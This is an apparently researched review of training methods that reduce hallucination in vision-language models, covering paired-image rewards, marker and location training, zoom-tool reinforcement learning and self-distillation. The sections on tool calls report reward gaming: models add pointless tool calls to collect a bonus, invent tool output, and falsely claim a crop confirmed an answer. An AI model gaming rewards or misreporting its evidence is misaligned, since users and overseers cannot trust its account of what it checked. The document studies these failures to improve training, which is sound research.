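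A reward that requires the image has to make the same text lead to different correct answers. Take one question, two pictures and two different right answers, a and b, and give the reward only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the pictures has a single set of probabilities p for both, so its expected reward is

p(a) × p(b) ≤ ¼

while a model that reads them can earn 1. In the invented training set with 95 parrots and five eagles, a model that always answers "parrot" would be right 95% of the time under the ordinary reward. With each parrot picture paired with an eagle picture, it would earn nothing. He and colleagues already score models on pairs of this kind, so the same idea could serve for training. A third version with the picture missing, where the right answer is to point that out, would cover the failure in OpenAI's chart test.

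SARGO also ties the reward to the image, by checking the statements in an answer against the picture. This works for open descriptions, which have no single right answer to compare against, but it needs reliable annotations.

Neither reward helps if the encoder is frozen and gives the two pictures identical vectors, because the decoder then can't earn more than a quarter of the paired reward, however long it trains.

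Comparing images during training also doesn't guarantee a large gain. Li and colleagues compared SARGO with mDPO, a version of DPO that trains on preferences between images as well as between answers. On Qwen3-VL-4B, mDPO lowered CHAIR-S from 55.0% to 48.3%, about a third of SARGO's improvement, and the captions covered fewer of the real objects.

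## Building markers and image tools into training

A developer can also bring markers, crops and detectors into the training itself, in the hope that the model keeps some of their benefit. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What goes in | What training optimises | Needed at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker training | Images with boxes, arrows, scribbles or numbers | Probability of the right answer | Markers, if the user wants to point at something |
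| Location training | Plain images with known object positions | Position first, then the answer | Sometimes a cropping tool or a detector |
| Tool training | Plain images, plus crops or drawings that the model requests | Reward for the final answer | The tool and extra steps |
| Self-distillation | A plain image for the model, a crop or marked image for a copy of it | Agreement between the two | The plain image only |

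### Training on marked images

A marker added at inference time works only if the model responds well to its style, and small changes in style can change accuracy a lot. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) addressed this by training a model on free-form markers such as scribbles and arrows. *List Items One by One* (2024) did the same for the numbered regions of Set-of-Mark prompting. It expanded LLaVA-1.5's instruction data with 30,000 examples in which the model lists the numbered objects in order.

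The resulting 13B model, SoM-LLaVA, scored 86.6 on POPE with plain images and 87.0 with numbered ones. Numbering the test images therefore made almost no difference, and whatever the model had learned carried over to unmarked pictures. The 7B version scored 86.5 on plain images. The original LLaVA-1.5 reached about 85.5% in both audits of contrastive decoding, so the gain is probably about one point. Comparing the two models can't show whether training with numbered images caused the gain, because SoM-LLaVA also had more training data. A control model would need to be trained on the same pictures and lists without the numbers.

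Marked examples made up only about 4% of SoM-LLaVA's instruction data, which may be why the model didn't come to depend on marks. A model trained mostly on marked pictures might do worse without marks. If every box in training surrounds a real object, the model might also learn that a box means something is there. A developer can guard against this by also drawing boxes around empty background and the wrong objects.

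### Giving the location before the answer

Another approach is to have the model output the position of the relevant object before it answers. Most models write the position as text, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue works badly in *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions*. If the correct coordinate is 3.1, the usual training loss penalises 3.2 and 4.1 about equally, because each differs from the target by one token. Their model instead outputs the position directly as four numbers and trains on the squared distance, which is 0.01 for 3.2 and 1 for 4.1. Trained on the same data as DeepEyes, a model that learned to zoom, it scored 2.6 points higher on V\*, a test of small details in large pictures. They also tested it on charts, counting and text-only reasoning, but not on hallucination.

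The evidence on hallucination is mixed. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe an object in a picture. With the ordinary loss, POPE accuracy fell below that of the original model. Adding a loss on individual image patches reversed this and raised accuracy. Accuracy probably fell with the ordinary loss because the phrases in RefCOCO refer to objects that are present, so the model never practises answering that something is missing.

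Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-FO1*, trained for that case. An outside detector proposes up to 100 regions, a second encoder turns each into a token, and the decoder answers with the numbers of the matching regions. The training data include categories that aren't in the picture, which the model has to reject. On COCO object detection, where false boxes lower the score, the 3B model reached 44.4, compared with 17.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The team measured 4.3 for ChatRex, an earlier model of the same type whose developers had reported 48.2. They don't explain the difference, but they note that earlier models often handle only categories that are present, so ChatRex may have drawn boxes for absent ones.

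Detection scores aren't a direct measure of hallucination in answers, however, and this design still needs the detector at use.

### Letting the model zoom and draw

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 popularised "thinking with images", in which the model decides for itself when to manipulate the picture. A typical system works as follows:

1. The model reads the picture and the question and writes some reasoning.
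2. It requests an operation, such as enlarging the area inside a box.
3. Software carries out the request and adds the new image to the sequence.
4. The model asks for another operation or answers.
5. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence if the answer is correct.

*DeepEyes* (2025) learned to zoom in on images through reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained their model on about 500,000 examples. The model writes short programs that crop, rotate or sharpen the picture, or do calculations.

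Training on such examples can itself cause hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the complete sequences, the model learned to make up the tool's output instead of waiting for it, and its score on a hallucination benchmark fell from 48.3% to 42.2%. When they excluded the tool's output from the loss, so that the model was no longer trained to predict it, the score rose to 50.2%.

Other systems draw directly on the image. Wu, Guan and colleagues did this for spatial reasoning in 2025, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did it for geometry in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of problems without drawing, a control that many other studies lack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% before training, 21.8% after training without drawing and 30.9% after training with it. InternVL3-8B and an older LLaVA model showed similar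 differences.

Chen and colleagues tested drawing only on geometry problems, where an auxiliary line adds a construction that the solution needs. It isn't clear that drawing would help as much with photographs, because a circle on a photograph can only point to something that is already there.

### Results on hallucination tests

DeepEyes appears to improve on its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on POPE. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent*, ran the base model again and got a higher baseline:

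| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, published | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rerun | 88.7 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| DeepEyes | 91.8 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 89.7 | 88.5 | 87.2 |

DeepEyes and the rerun baseline both average 87.7 on POPE, so the gain disappears. All three versions of POPE use the same present objects, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the questions about absent objects. DeepEyes scores 7.8 points lower on the adversarial version than on the random one. Since half the questions concern absent objects, its rate of false "yes" answers must be about 15.6 points higher on the adversarial version, and therefore at least 15.6% there. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training reported only 5.0% of the absent objects in the adversarial version. The figures come from different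 laboratories, but they suggest that learning to zoom made the model more likely to report plausible objects that weren't there.

Yang and colleagues' own model passes each crop to a copy of itself, which answers in text. In a test without the zooming procedure, the model scored 0.7 points above the rerun baseline, so this small gain must come from the weights.

Thyme did better, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the hallucination benchmark from 48.3% to 55.6%. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on the same questions without tools, so the gain may not come from the tools. A version rewarded only for correct answers and the right format scored 58.2%. Adding a reward for tool use, given when the model's code ran, lowered the score to 52.2% and led the model to write more code, including needless crops and trivial sums.

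Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, provide the broadest comparison. RePOPE is POPE with corrected labels, HaloQuest contains questions designed to provoke hallucination, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. All the models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. FaithTWI is the one that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained:

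| Model | HaloQuest | VizWiz | AMBER | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithTWI | 70.7 | 57.1 | 87.3 | 93.6 |
| CodeV | 62.2 | 54.9 | 84.7 | 91.1 |
| PixelReasoner | 54.4 | 49.1 | 87.9 | 93.6 |
| DeepEyes | 47.5 | 46.1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| Thyme | 34.5 | 44.3 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| FaithTWI without unanswerable questions | 31.7 | 40.3 | 73.7 | 79.7 |

The comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it doesn't show whether any of these models hallucinates less than the one it started from. It does show that much of FaithTWI's advantage came from the roughly 7.5% of its training questions that were unanswerable because software had hidden the relevant part of the picture. When trained without those questions, FaithTWI did worse than every other model listed here on all four tests. Learning to decline to answer seems to matter at least as much as learning to zoom, and Ahmed and colleagues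 taught a model to decline on blank or wrong pictures without any tools.

If every edited picture came with an unanswerable question, the model could learn to decline to answer whenever it noticed an edit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore also made pictures with the same kind of edit in a place irrelevant to the question, so the right answer stayed the same.

### Tool calls that the model ignores

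A zoom can correct an error only if the model uses the enlarged image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on V\* by replacing the first crop a model requested. Sometimes they supplied a crop that contained the object in question, and sometimes a random crop that didn't:

| Model | Reports object in a crop without it | Denies object in a crop with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
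| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost every time, even when the crop did not contain it, so it hallucinated about the image that was meant to prevent hallucination. CodeV nearly always answered that the object was absent, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region.

When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, false reports about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. Over the same period, accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The model was getting better at answering from the whole picture, so it needed the crop less. At the end of training, it was less accurate on V\* with the tool than without it.

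Thyme made such a call in one of its failures. Asked for the number on a train, the model first wrote that it was 2001, then cropped an irrelevant part of the picture and wrote that the crop confirmed the number. The answer was correct, so a reward based on the answer alone would also reinforce the false claim about the crop.

A bonus for using tools adds to the problem. In Yang and colleagues' version of the DeepEyes reward, a correct answer earns 0.8, plus 1.2 if the model called a tool. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without looking at the crop would average 0.56 without a call and 1.40 with a pointless one. Yang and colleagues found that their model even added calls after it had answered. They stopped this by giving the bonus only for calls made before the answer, but the model can still get it without using the result.

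But the bonus can't be the only cause, because FaithTWI's reward has no such bonus, and a version that skipped the first stage of training still reported the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it. That first stage used only 1,000 examples. In some, the model recovers from a crop that missed the object, and in others it searches several regions and concludes that it can't answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues give more weight to their choice of questions for reinforcement learning. They keep a question only if

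accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a fixed minimum, and they measure both accuracies on the current model. A question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time without the crop and 80% with it stays in. If training raises the first figure to 78%, the crop hardly helps any more and the question should drop out. They also reward correct answers without a tool call on questions the model can already answer that way. This is a sensible design, but removing both parts raised false reports only from 2.2% to 7.4%. The 1,000 examples made a far larger difference on this test.

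### Wrong crops and computing cost

A model that does trust its crops has the opposite problem, because a wrong crop can mislead it. Let c be the chance that the crop shows the right place, a₁ the accuracy with a right crop and a₀ the accuracy with a wrong one. Zooming improves on a plain accuracy of a only if

c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀ > a

If a model scores 70% on the plain picture, 90% with a right crop and 40% with a wrong one, cropping raises its score only if more than 60% of its crops are right. When the object is absent, there is no right place to crop. In one of Thyme's published successes, the question was about small three-wheeled vehicles in a street scene. The model enlarged the lower left corner, found none, and correctly answered that the picture contained none. But a crop of one corner can't establish that, because there might have been one elsewhere in the picture.

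Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Thinking with Images*, distinguish errors in choosing the crop from errors in interpreting it, and found both in real outputs. Their remedy runs at inference time. The model makes up to 32 attempts at each question, and software scores every stage of an attempt by

w = −(1/k) Σ hᵢ

where the sum covers the k tokens at which the model was least certain and hᵢ is the entropy at each. The software discards attempts with low scores at either stage. The others vote, and an attempt counts for more if the model became more certain after it received the crop.

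On V\* questions about object attributes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.3% with a single attempt, 80.0% with a simple majority vote and 85.2% with this method. The crops left after filtering were still inaccurate. On TreeBench, a test with known correct regions, they overlapped those regions by only 35% to 41% on average. Li and colleagues didn't test hallucination, and I don't expect their filter to catch hallucinations from a model like DeepEyes if it is confident about objects that aren't in its crops.

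The method also takes a lot of compute. Stopping hopeless attempts early avoids about 61% of the text that 32 full attempts would produce, but still leaves the equivalent of about 12 attempts per question. Even a single attempt takes more compute than a plain answer, because each crop adds image tokens and another round of reasoning, and FaithTWI allows up to eight rounds. Training also takes a lot of compute. Thyme needed more than 1,200 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with a little over 200 for the stage before it.

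### Learning from a copy that gets a better view

Self-distillation avoids the extra work of using crops, markers or tools after training. During training, a copy of the model (the teacher) receives a better view of the evidence, while the model itself (the student) receives only the plain picture. The student learns to give the teacher's answers.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this with crops. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability of each word in it while looking at a crop of the relevant detail. The correction for a word is

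δ = log p(word | crop) − log p(word | plain picture)

A positive δ means that the student should make the word more probable. But the teacher may also prefer a different style, or react to the crop in ways that have nothing to do with the evidence. Xie and colleagues therefore run the teacher again with part of the crop blacked out and compute

v = log p(word | crop) − log p(word | damaged crop)

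They apply the correction only if δ and v have the same sign. In their training data, the signs conflicted for 39.1% of the words.

Suppose the student gives "parrot" a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it 20% with the crop and 50% with the damaged crop. Then δ is −1.10 and v is −0.92. The signs agree, so the correction should make "parrot" less probable.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B, all with the plain picture at use:

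| Training | Average on six tests of visual detail | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 88.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9 | 87.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 69.7 | 86.4 |
| Vision-OPD, an earlier self-distillation method | 77.1 | 89.1 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Self-distillation greatly improved the perception of detail but raised the POPE score by only 0.4 points, or about 40 answers if the test used all 9,000 questions. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered the score by nearly two points, so self-distillation seems to prevent that drop. POPE mostly asks about everyday objects that the model can already recognise without a crop, which may explain the small gain.

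The method's formula may be another reason. It multiplies each correction by σ(v/0.1), where σ is the logistic function. For a word that the evidence strongly supports, with v at +0.92, this weight is almost 1. For "parrot" in the example, with v at −0.92, it is about 0.0001. If the software follows the printed formula, the correction almost vanishes for the words that the evidence most clearly refutes. A weight based on the absolute value of v would be the same in both cases and might reduce hallucination more.

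### An experiment with drawn markers

These self-distillation methods use crops. No one seems to have published a hallucination test of a version in which the teacher sees a drawn marker instead. Markers suit this training better in one respect. A crop can reveal details that the student can't learn to see, because they were lost when software shrank the plain picture. A marker mostly redirects attention to evidence that is also in the plain picture, so the student has a better chance of learning to use it.

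A suitable loss would compare the two sets of word probabilities at every step of the student's answer:

L = Σ_t KL( p_teacher(· | marked image, question, text so far) ‖ p_student(· | plain image, question, text so far) )

The teacher has to be better than the student for this to work. In Woo and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen marker barely changed LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate, so there would be nothing to learn from it. The developer could use the training labels to pick the marker that gives the best answer for each picture. But picking the best of eight attempts improves the answers even if the markers do nothing. The experiment therefore needs a control with the same selection:

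| Version | Teacher's image in training | Image at test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No training | Plain |
| Original model with markers | No training | Marked |
| Marker distillation | Best of eight markers | Plain |
| Control | Best of eight meaningless changes, such as a dot in a corner | Plain |

Both trained versions should use the same pictures, questions and number of training steps, so that the difference between them is the effect of the markers. Comparing the marker-distilled model with the original model given marked images shows how much of the inference-time gain has moved into the weights. A further control could be a model trained on the same pictures with the correct answers and no teacher.

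The test pictures should have no markers, and some should come from a dataset not used in training. All versions should use greedy decoding, and the results should separately list the present objects each version finds and the absent objects it reports, along with caption length and coverage. The test should also include questions about attributes and relations, since markers may help most with those.

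The test also has to be large. If each version were tested on an independent sample, each would need about 6,700 questions about absent objects to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 5% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. POPE has 4,500 such questions. Giving every version the same questions reduces the number needed, but a few hundred would not be enough.

### Where the correction happens

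Tool training is hard to classify as either retraining or post-processing. It counts as training because developers change the model's weights. The model learns when to request a crop and how to interpret it, but it receives the new visual evidence only at inference. Removing the tool therefore removes the part of the correction that depends on that evidence.

Removing FaithTWI's zoom tool also shows how much of its gain depends on zooming at inference. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.9%, while FaithTWI scored 71.5% without the tool and 77.3% with it. Of the 9.4 points gained, 5.8 depend on zooming and 3.6 remain without it. A version that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained on the same kind of questions without tools scored 70.6%, so training alone did not replace zooming.

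To a user, DeepEyes works much like FaithTWI, but its gains come from training rather than from cropping pictures at inference. Its accuracy on V\* rose during training even without the cropping tool, and using the tool then lowered it slightly. FaithTWI gets more than half of its gain on large pictures from what it does at inference.
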